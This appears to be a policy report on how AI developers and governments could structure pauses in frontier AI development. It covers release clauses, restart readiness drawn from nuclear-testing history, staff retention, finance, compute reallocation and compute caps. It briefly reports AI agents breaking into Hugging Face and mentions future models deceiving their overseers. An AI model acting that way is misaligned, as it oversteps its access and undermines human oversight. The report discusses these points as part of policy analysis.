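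Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that it amounts to much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good ones speed up to get there before the bad ones. Any company can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they all race now and put off restraint until a point that each judges for itself. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is still a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

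### What governments could write

Governments that require a pause by law face no antitrust problem, but they still have to decide what ends it. Lifland and the AI Futures Project propose an American pause and want work to resume as slowly as possible if talks with China fail during it.

"As slowly as possible" makes this a graded release, and the formula for lost lead gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead, and China would need *T* months at its normal speed to reach a dangerous capability. If the United States wants to get there no later than China, the lowest share of its normal speed that it can keep is:

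*f* = 1 − *L* / *T*

If the United States led China by six months and China were 12 months from the danger, the United States could work at half speed. If China were three years from the danger, the United States would have to work at 83 percent of its normal speed. So a country gains most from resuming slowly when the danger is close, which is also when a mistake about the rival's progress would be hardest to correct. The calculation leaves out the help a follower gets from the leader's discoveries. Including it would allow the United States to go somewhat slower.

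The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that takes almost the opposite approach. The treaty would have no end date. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the treaty's inspectors make sure it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If a country tried to build it anyway, the others could act to stop it.

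This follows from MIRI's view of the danger. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, a release clause is worthless to a complying country, because it would only free that country to cause the same disaster. Someone who thinks a careful developer could build superintelligence safely would find the same terms alarming, because a country that joined could not lawfully resume development if the inspectors failed and a rival got ahead. A drafter has to settle this disagreement before choosing between a release and a penalty.

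Almost all of these texts leave the decision to a party whose own work it would affect. The shared auditor is the clearest exception, but antitrust law makes it hard for companies to appoint one.

| Text | What starts the restraint or change | Who decides | If nobody decides | What lifts the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 clause | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards stay | OpenAI loosens them if its four conditions hold |
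| Anthropic, when it leads | A highly capable model and clear evidence of no close rival | Anthropic | Work continues | A strong safety argument, or the loss of a significant lead |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all close rivals have contained the risk | Anthropic | Work continues | Anthropic matches their safety |
| Anthropic, June 2026 offer | Other frontier developers verifiably pause | Left open | Work continues | Left open |
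| *Coordinated Pausing*, auditor version | A model fails its tests | The auditor | Work continues | The models meet safety thresholds |
| Irving | The company chooses to pause | The company | Pause continues, unless it has an end date | Others do not follow |
| Alexander, Plan C | Superintelligence is close and careful companies lead | Those companies | Race continues | Less careful rivals are about to catch up |
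| AI Futures Project | The United States chooses to pause | The US government | Pause continues | Talks fail, and work resumes slowly |
| MIRI draft treaty | The treaty takes effect | Member countries | Restraint continues | No release, even for a country that leaves |

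## Keeping staff, know-how and funding ready

How quickly a developer regains its former speed after a pause depends on what it has kept. The restart times in the earlier worked example were invented, but the American return to nuclear testing in 1961 provides real ones. During a moratorium of almost three years, the United States had kept many of its underground testers employed on other work but had dismantled its organisation for testing in the atmosphere.

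### Two weeks underground, eight months in the air

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, a pace that must have taken long preparation. (Ogle was a scientist who helped run the American tests, and four colleagues finished the book after his death.)

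On 5 September 1961, President Kennedy ordered American nuclear tests "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout" (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The first took place in Nevada ten days later. Kennedy did not authorise atmospheric tests until 24 April 1962, according to an official chronology hosted by ICAAD. They began the next day, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

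The Nevada site was ready largely by luck. During the moratorium the government used it for nuclear rocket research, experiments on digging with explosives and a programme to detect underground tests. This work paid for tunnels and kept the contractors busy. The weapons laboratories kept their test staff "under one guise or another", as Ogle puts it, and some contractors moved experienced people to other jobs within the firm. Ogle's colleagues conclude that people and equipment stay ready only if they are used for "closely related and clearly useful activities".

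The Pacific organisation had no such work. Its military task force shrank and then disbanded on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet tests. In October the head of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that opening a Pacific site for a long series would take at least six months. Time magazine reported that the new task force had 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, and quoted Ogle as saying that the preparations normally took two years.

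Deciding took up part of the eight months. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted atmospheric tests, but the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that his science adviser thought the country would be safe without them for the time being. Kennedy approved the resumption on 10 October and gave final approval on 2 March, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In between, officials kept changing which tests to run and where. In the autumn, some of them had thought that aircraft could drop a few existing bombs within weeks. A government that only wanted to show it could test again might therefore have done so much sooner.

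The underground figure also overstates readiness. Austin Betts, the general in charge of preparations at the Atomic Energy Commission, told the laboratories that the date of the first test mattered more than what they measured. Two weeks before the Soviet tests, he had judged that only about four of the planned explosions could produce useful data with reasonable certainty. An AI developer might likewise start a training run within days to show a rival that it had resumed work, but need months to return to full speed.

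Secrecy had made matters worse. During the summer, Betts was instructed to do nothing the press could pick up, and he could see no quiet way to drill test holes. At the end of August the laboratories still had no permission to drill, and nobody had ordered the extra cable. An AI agreement should list the preparations it permits, so that a party can make them openly.

### Paying for readiness

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff remembered that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 after a moratorium, and they insisted on four safeguards: strong weapons laboratories, a vigorous underground test programme, better monitoring of other countries, and readiness to resume the banned tests promptly. The Kennedy administration promised to provide them.

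The readiness safeguard was well funded at first. The Air Force supplied specially equipped aircraft, and laboratory staff who had worked on the 1962 tests joined the exercises. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the funding went to other programmes. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The laboratories and the underground testing programme lasted better because the country was using them.

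The same thing happened after the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. President Clinton required the government to be able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months, and *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* still lists that as the country's readiness time. Auditors and the Department of Energy have disagreed about whether the government could meet that timeline.

| Year | Assessment | Money |
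|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Auditors find the 36-month target at risk | $10 million a year planned, $15 million needed |
| 2006 | The department says it has regained a solid 24 months | Funding peaks |
| 2009 | Auditors find further decline since 2002 | $15.7 million a year spent since 2004, $17.5 million needed |
| 2011 | The department says it can meet 24 to 36 months, or 6 to 10 for a very simple test | No separate budget since 2010 |

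The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) reports that the Nevada organisations had lost nearly half their test-experienced staff in five years, and that almost half the remaining ones could retire within the next five. Some computers were too old for their makers to support, and programmers would have had to rewrite hundreds of programs to run on newer machines.

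Seven years later, managers had identified 183 key posts but only 122 qualified people, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009). Even with 46 of them covering more than one post, 34 critical posts had nobody to fill them, and 30 of the 122 had never taken part in a test. Training had dwindled to tabletop exercises and lunchtime seminars. The auditors blamed the budget, but the government had been spending slightly more than the 2002 estimate of $15 million a year, so the price of readiness had probably risen as experienced people left.

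The Department of Energy's claim of solid 24-month readiness comes from its *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011). The claim is hard to reconcile with the audits, and only a nuclear test could settle the matter. The site's managers also told the auditors in 2009 that they could still meet the deadline.

The estimate of 6 to 10 months came from a task force that included the directors of the three weapons laboratories. The task force assumed a national emergency, extra money and waivers of safety and environmental rules. Without waivers, the safety studies alone could miss the deadline, since the site's contractor estimated in 2009 that they would take nearly four years. After President Trump's testing announcement in 2025, CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* judged that an underground test probably could not be done even within a few months.

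An AI developer that pauses for safety can hardly plan to skip its safety checks when it restarts. The time it allows for restarting therefore has to include these checks, and it should complete as many as it can during the pause.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The programme of simulation and experiments that replaced testing also kept the country's weapons designers employed. They refurbished old warheads and, between 1997 and 2011, carried out 26 "subcritical" experiments. These use high explosives on plutonium underground, much as a test does, but produce no nuclear yield. The Department of Energy considers them the closest practice to a real test. One in 2006 was the first to use a vertical layout like that of a real test, and it revealed many unexpected problems.

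The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi doubted in 1995 that such substitutes would be enough. They argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn on the job and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped designing and testing, this knowledge might gradually disappear, and nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented".

The usual example of lost know-how is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, but when it later set out to refurbish the warheads, engineers failed several times to make the material again (the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*). The Government Accountability Office found that the agency responsible for the warheads had spent $69 million on the problem. The first refurbished warhead slipped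 from September 2007 to September 2008. According to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed*, the agency had "kept few records of the process", and almost all the experts had retired or left.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes that the country had lost its expertise and says the auditors blamed bad management. The agency had a plan for the risk but failed to carry it out properly. Both accounts can be true, because the know-how had gone and a better-run programme would have coped with the loss sooner. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, later traced the trouble to an impurity that the old process had left in the material and the new one removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have omitted that fact.

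People can also fail to notice what they have lost. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that during the moratorium the laboratories had certified some weapons without testing them because they trusted their computer codes too much. When testing resumed, some of those weapons worked and others did not. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, so he had reason to stress the failures, but he was admitting to his own laboratory's mistakes. AI researchers who spent a pause designing a large model on paper could likewise put too much trust in their predictions of how it would train.

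### What a training team has to keep

A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips and the connections between them fail, and the model's error rate sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Staff then have to decide whether to carry on, go back to an earlier saved copy or change the settings, and a wrong decision can waste weeks of compute. They learn to make these decisions mostly through practice.

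| What to keep | What goes wrong during a pause | How to keep it working |
|---|---|---|
| People who can run large training jobs | They leave or lose practice | Practice runs, with two people for each role |
| Training code | New chips and software break it | Run it every week on current hardware |
| Data pipelines, the programs that collect and filter training data | Licences lapse and sources change | Process a small batch regularly |
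| Saved models, with everything needed to continue training them | Files are incomplete, or new code cannot load them | Load them and train for a few steps |

The pause could allow practice runs. Many faults appear only when all the chips are working together, so three days on the whole cluster may be better practice than a month on a few hundred chips. If the full run would take 90 days, a three-day practice run would use about 3 percent of its compute.

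Practice runs can also advance AI development. Drafters can set subcritical nuclear experiments apart because they have no nuclear yield, but AI has no similar dividing line, since researchers develop many of their better methods in small experiments. An agreement could permit developers only to repeat runs they have already completed, with the same code and data except for changes needed to make them work on current machines. An evaluator inside the company could check the differences. The team would practise on real faults, and the developer would gain little that was new.

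These drills would also measure the restart time, which the Nevada managers had no way to do. A developer that claims it can restart in two weeks should have its practice run going smoothly within two weeks of an unannounced order. If that takes six weeks, the developer should use six weeks when it estimates how much of its lead it would lose.

### Staff who may not wait

Many employees of AI companies are paid partly in shares or options, so their wealth depends on the company's growth, which a pause puts at risk. A rival that keeps training can offer them shares with better prospects and the work they were hired to do. Some will press management to end the pause early, and some will leave. Each departure lengthens the restart, and it also speeds up the rival if the employee goes there.

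Employees have made a leading AI company reverse a decision before. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within days. The dispute wasn't about a pause, and the employees' motives were mixed, since a sale of their shares was pending, but the episode shows how little a board can do without its staff.

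Many employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they were asking for an international effort and might feel differently about a pause that only their own employer observed.

Ogle found that most of the experienced testers stayed through the 34-month nuclear testing moratorium. But they had other interesting work, and no competing American company was trying to hire them to develop weapons faster. An AI developer that pauses alone should expect to lose people more quickly.

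Even slow losses matter if each job depends on one person. Suppose a training team has ten people, each the only one who can do their job, and they leave at the rate the 2002 audit found in Nevada, about half in five years. The chance that all ten are still there after six months is 50 percent. If two people can do each job, the chance that every job is still covered rises to about 96 percent. This assumes that people leave independently. If a rival hires half the team at once, having a second person for each job helps much less.

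Retention pay is the most direct way to keep staff during a pause. Employees should receive it on fixed dates, whether or not the pause has ended, because a bonus tied to the restart of training would give them a reason to want the pause to end. It should be in cash, because more shares would tie them even more closely to the company's growth. Developers can't rely on non-compete contracts instead, because California, where the leading US developers are based, generally doesn't enforce them.

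Retention pay could be cheap compared with keeping a compute cluster ready. Paying 200 key people an extra $1 million each would cost $200 million, which may be less than the cluster costs in a month. But paying only those 200 would annoy everyone else, and the company would have to decide in advance who was key.

Money will not keep staff who expect to return to a worse job. The company can promise in writing that they will return to the same team and seniority, and that doing other work during the pause will not hurt their chances of promotion. It can also extend the deadlines for using share options. None of this will compensate people who joined to build the world's most capable model if another company builds it instead.

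### Money for a pause

Anthropic once promised to prepare for this cost. Its early Responsible Scaling Policy said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. Anthropic also expected partners to keep their access to existing models during the pause, so it would still have had some income.

As a hypothetical example of the reserve this would take, suppose a developer spends $2 billion a month, which it can't cut without losing staff or compute, and earns $1.5 billion a month from its existing models. If sales hold steady, it needs $3 billion for a six-month pause. If monthly sales fall by 5 percent each month because rivals release better models, it needs about $4 billion for six months and about $10 billion, or two and a half times as much, for 12 months.

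Investors normally cover such a gap because they expect growth, so a pause is a bad time to ask them for more. A developer that is serious about the option should raise the money beforehand. It should also check its loans and leases for terms that a pause would breach, such as minimum revenue. The fate of the 1963 safeguard suggests setting aside the whole sum at the start, since a budget that managers review every year is easy to cut while the pause still looks unlikely.

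Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it is doubtful whether its financial promise survived. The person who led the policy's rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Anthropic now separates what it expects to achieve regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

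Anthropic's present policy still commits it to delay its work in some cases when it is ahead, and such a delay would cost money. Anthropic could make that commitment more believable by publishing how many months of delay it could afford while keeping its training staff and compute contracts. An outside auditor could confirm the number without revealing the company's accounts.

### Can AI systems replace the missing staff?

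Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so losing an engineer there should do less damage than it would have three years ago. A model can read the entire codebase, explain it to a newcomer and repair code that a new generation of chips has broken. It also remains available when engineers retire or join a rival.

AI systems may also reduce the Fogbank problem. When an AI agent does the work, the company can keep a record of every command it ran and every result it got, including the failed attempts that people rarely write up. That record might contain the equivalent of Fogbank's impurity, such as a setting that nobody knew was important. A person or another model would still have to find it among millions of lines of logs.

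However, writing code is only part of the job. Human staff may still decide which experiments get a large share of the compute, or whether to abandon a run that has already cost a great deal. The share of code that a model writes is weak evidence of who makes those decisions. If models increasingly make them, staff will get less practice and be less able to notice when a model is wrong, which is a serious weakness in a team that has paused because it does not fully trust its models.

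If the terms of the pause forbid a developer to use its most capable models for research, the developer cannot count on those models to keep its code working. A drafter could allow the models to do maintenance only, but repairing training code is hard to distinguish from improving it, so an evaluator would need to see what the models had changed.

A developer can find out how much it depends on particular people by asking a team that has never run a large job to restart one, using only the records and AI systems that would be available after a pause. If the team succeeds quickly, the developer can worry less about resignations. It should also assume that a rival with similar models can restart just as quickly, and so has a shorter breakout time than it would if people were doing the work.

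## Moving compute and researchers to safety or non-frontier work

A developer that keeps its chips and training staff through a pause has to find other work for them. Its choice affects how much the pause costs, how soon it can end, and how much it restrains frontier development, because some of the alternatives to frontier research also advance the frontier.

### How much compute a pause frees

Developers use compute for research and training, and for inference, or running finished models to answer users' requests. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research and training a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

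The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of a company's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's compute budget for research and training in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they took 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released.

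If those proportions still hold, a developer like OpenAI would free about half its compute by halting all research and training, but only about 5 percent by halting final training runs alone. Halting only the final runs would also let experiments continue, along with much of the search for better methods.

### What 100,000 chips cost in a month

A developer that owns 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 72 to a rack, has 1,389 racks. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install a rack and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run it. (Estimates of the purchase price alone range from $3 million to $6.5 million.) Spread over five years, the installed cost is $132 million a month for the whole cluster. Running it adds about $38 million a month at the midpoint, including about $14 million for electricity if each rack and its cooling draw 175 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.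 The total is about $170 million a month.

We can estimate the rent from a large recent deal. In June 2026, SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, was renting about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). That is $5.27 per chip per hour, although some of the chips were older than the GB300. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a similar median posted price of $5.45 for the newest chips in November. At SpaceX's rate, the example cluster would bring in $385 million a month.

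Using the chips to serve customers could earn more than renting them out. Anthropic earned about $1.67 in 2025 for every dollar it spent on inference compute, so chips that would rent for $385 million might bring in $640 million if enough customers wanted the extra capacity. The recall times below are rough judgements, except the one for renting, which comes from SpaceX's contracts.

| Use of the cluster | Monthly result | Time to take it back | How it advances the frontier |
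|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Loses $155 million | Days | It doesn't |
| Serving customers | Earns up to $470 million | Days, or months under some contracts | Income and usage data |
| Safety research | Loses $170 million | Days | Methods that also improve products |
| Smaller specialised models | Loses $170 million, less any sales | Days | Training methods that work at larger scale |
| Renting out | Earns $215 million | Three to six months | Whatever the tenant does with it |

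Leaving the cluster idle would therefore leave its owner about $370 million a month worse off than renting it out, or $2.2 billion over a six-month pause. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose more from idle chips than the table shows, because they own very little of their hardware. A developer that rented this cluster at SpaceX's rate would pay $385 million a month for idle chips.

The rent is estimated for one developer pausing alone. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and that the five large developers it tracks together used about three and a half times as much. If all five halted research at the same time and each freed half its compute, roughly a fifth of the world's supply would come onto the market at once. Rents would fall sharply, so each developer would earn less from a joint pause than the amount in the table.

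Five years is an accounting convention, and chips can lose value faster or slower than that. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı's median rental price fell by 40 percent for the oldest group of chips but rose by 19 percent for the H100 and its contemporaries because compute was scarce. A developer that leaves its chips idle can't be sure which of these trends they will follow.

### Getting the compute back

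SpaceX wanted the option to recall its chips when it made its deal with Anthropic, though it was not pausing for safety. Link delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites (Constantin, 2026, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), so it moved its own training to a newer site and rented Colossus 1 out. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said SpaceX had asked for a short lease because "we might need it back at some point" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Under the June terms, either company could cancel on 90 days' notice once three months had passed.

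By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month. Under the new terms, neither could give notice before January 2027 on one contract or March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX could not recover the chips before April under the first and the end of May under the second. If a developer working at half speed had to wait six months for chips, it would lose three months of lead.

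Rental income also weakens a developer's motive to recall its compute. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from these rentals, and Musk had sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. If a developer rents out its chips during a pause, its shareholders might prefer to keep renting them out when the pause ends.

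A developer can shorten the wait by renting out capacity on interruptible terms, as cloud companies do when they charge less for capacity they can take back within minutes. It can also reclaim capacity from its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge less for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours, and a developer could drop those jobs first. Customers who have paid for guaranteed capacity are harder to displace, because taking their chips means slower service or breach of contract, and some would leave for a rival.

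Some chips can serve users but cannot train a frontier model. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results continuously, so they need very fast links and usually have to sit in the same place. A small group of chips can answer a user's request by itself, so companies can spread inference across many sites and buy inference-only chips. A developer that replaced its training cluster with such hardware during a pause would have plenty of compute but nowhere to do pretraining. The chips would still have some use in research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts at a task, which inference chips do well.

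Drafters sometimes want recall to be hard. For a deal with China, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours "inference-only retrofitting", altering data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Inspectors could then verify the pause much more easily. But a country that had complied would have to undo the alterations before it could restart training, so the parties should measure how long that takes on one data centre before they convert the rest.

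Giving up compute altogether is the riskiest choice because it may be hard to get back. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that almost no rental capacity was available in early 2026. Even a developer that finds some will pay more to get it quickly. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

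### How redirected work leaks into capability

Safety research has improved products before. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, trained AI systems using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

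Small experiments can also improve frontier models. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. It concluded that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little data. It then trained a model with a quarter of the parameters of its previous flagship on about four times as much data, and the smaller model performed better for the same compute. A pause that banned large runs but allowed small ones would have permitted every experiment that led to DeepMind's conclusion.

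How much a specialised model contributes to frontier AI development depends on what it is for. A model that predicts protein shapes uses different data from a chatbot and does little to speed up AI research. A coding model can speed it up much more, because AI research consists largely of writing code. A drafter who permits "non-frontier models" should exclude coding models or limit them separately, whatever their size.

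A developer that pauses and rents out its compute can still speed up frontier research if its tenant is a frontier developer. Anthropic uses the chips it rents from SpaceX mainly to serve its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, but that frees other chips that Anthropic can use for research. A lease that forbade frontier training would not prevent this. A pausing developer would do better to choose tenants that have no frontier programme. There are many, since frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute.

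Safety monitoring absorbs a lot of compute and probably does little to advance capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But a developer cannot count those chips as a reserve for the restart, because it will need the monitoring even more once it resumes training new models.

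This leakage raises *f*, the share of normal speed that the developer keeps. A higher *f* protects the developer's lead but shortens the delay. A developer worried about rivals therefore has a reason to choose the permitted work with the most leakage and call it safety research.

### Battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

The naval powers faced a similar question in 1922, when the Washington treaty left them with half-built ships they could no longer finish. The treaty let each power convert two of these hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal carrier limit of 27,000. The United States scrapped four of its six unfinished battlecruisers and turned the other two into the Lexington and Saratoga, which together took up nearly half of its carrier allowance of 135,000 tons. Japan picked two battlecruisers, but an earthquake wrecked one in 1923, so it converted the battleship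 Kaga instead. The other battlecruiser became the carrier Akagi.

At the time, most admirals expected carriers to scout for the battleships. The American pair entered service in late 1927. In a January 1929 exercise, the Saratoga left the main fleet and launched around 70 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires judged the raid a success. In December 1941, the Akagi and Kaga were two of the six Japanese carriers whose aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. American carrier aircraft later sank Japan's giant battleships, the Musashi and the Yamato.

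The conversions were not the main reason carriers overtook battleships. Britain already had carriers, the other navies planned to build them, and aircraft improved enormously over those 20 years. The treaty's drafters had also considered carriers and capped their tonnage. But they set the tightest limits on the kind of ship they thought most important, and the hulls and money this freed went into carriers, which replaced it.

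A limit on pretraining could also push researchers towards other ways of making models more capable. In 2024 developers began to get large gains by using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering, without a correspondingly larger pretraining run. A treaty that capped pretraining in 2023 would have pushed researchers towards that method sooner. An agreement that restricts one kind of work should therefore also require tests of what the resulting models can do, and set a date for the parties to review the list of permitted uses.

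### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists, many of them unpaid for months, would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, paid these scientists to do civilian research. The US Department of Energy started its own programme the same year, pairing former Soviet institutes with American laboratories and companies.

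The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Department of Energy's programme in 1999. Of the $63.5 million spent by June 1998, only 37 percent had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union, while American national laboratories had received 51 percent and American companies 12 percent. The auditors also found that some of the scientists the programme was paying were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction.

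The auditors looked again in 2007, when the department claimed to have supported 16,770 scientists. In the 97 projects whose payment records they reviewed, more than half of the people paid had never claimed any experience with such weapons. About 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union ended. Officials at Russian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

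The programmes may still have achieved their main aim. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it. Survey answers are weak evidence of what the scientists would actually have done, but they suggest that the grants kept people at home. The grants also helped to keep the weapons institutes staffed, which the donors had not intended.

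An AI developer that moves its training team to safety research for six months keeps the team employed and in practice. The move therefore works as a capacity hedge, which is why a suspicious rival would object to it. The audits suggest that the rival should ask for a list showing which team each person came from, what they did there and how much of their time has moved. Such a list would be much harder to pad than a total of "researchers moved to safety", which could include new graduates and people who spend one day a week on it.

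### Does safety research need better models?

Some opponents of a pause reject the idea of moving researchers to safety work. They argue that safety research advances by testing ideas on real systems, seeing what fails and trying again, and that a pause would confine researchers to models whose problems they have already largely solved. They point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study. The field produced a lot of theory in that period, much of which has proved hard to apply to the systems developers later built.

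The argument that safety research needs more capable models is weaker now than it was in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best available model. During a pause, researchers would still have the existing frontier models, which have plenty of unsolved problems. For example, they could study why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a more capable model.

Several months of redirected research should be productive, but over several years the returns would probably shrink unless the agreement let researchers build somewhat stronger models under close supervision. Some dangers may appear only in models that are much better at deceiving their overseers, and researchers who have never seen such a model would be guessing at them. Better models can also do more of the safety research themselves. For these reasons, Alexander would save a lead for a late pause. The AI Futures Project also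 thinks that time gained late is worth more than time gained early.

Restrictions meant to stop leakage can cause the same problem. A safety team barred from using its company's newest model, or the code that trained it, will study systems that differ from the ones it is supposed to make safe.

### Capping research compute

Regulators could avoid deciding what counts as safety research by limiting the compute for everything else. The AI Futures Project proposes that US law require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check the shares. The simplest version sets the customer share at 100 percent, which amounts to a pause on frontier training. The group offers this version as a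 stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

A developer could get around the rules by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the developer's models and send it back, because running the models for that firm would count as serving customers. The proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use.

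For safety research, the proposal would by default require a company to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals how its models are built. A company that used this compute for capability research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. An auditor would only have to check that the company published the work, not judge what it was for. But any capability gains would still occur, and publication would spread them to competitors, including any that have already defected. If the restraint has a release clause, the complying developer should also be free to stop publishing when the clause takes effect.

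When the group models these rules, it assumes that a fifth of the safety research leaks, advancing capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Capability work would then get the equivalent of 10 percent of the company's compute, or 17.5 percent if half leaked. The assumption matters a great deal and has little evidence behind it, so it is sensible to start with a safety minimum of only 5 percent, as proposed, and raise it if the leakage looks tolerable.

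A cap set as a percentage also loosens as the company grows. Suppose a developer like OpenAI cuts the share of its compute that goes to research and training from 50 percent to 5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 5 percent would be as much compute as the original 50 percent after about 20 months, or after about 14 if a fifth of the safety research leaked. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure what the models can do and adjust the percentages accordingly. This would deal with growth if the government measured well and was willing to tighten the cap.

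Another of its options is a waiting period that would bar a company from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after the model finished training. The rule has little effect while AI progress is slow and a large one if new models start to speed up the development of their successors. It also limits one kind of leakage that a compute cap misses, in which a much better model does more research with the same 5 percent of the chips.

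Caps work well with a release clause because the developer keeps the chips, using them to run its own models for its own customers, and the regulator can free them by raising the cap. The developer would still need time to move its customers, but it would not have to wait for a tenant's lease to end.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to *Sam Altman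 and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of later reporting by The New Yorker, the team received between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. If the people who were supposed to receive the compute could not tell what OpenAI owed them, no outsider could have checked whether OpenAI delivered it.

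Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's pledge committed less than it seemed to, because it covered only a share of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 20 percent of what it was using at the end of 2023 would have been about 1.2 percent of what it was using two years later. The chips OpenAI had "secured" may have included some on order, which would raise the figure.

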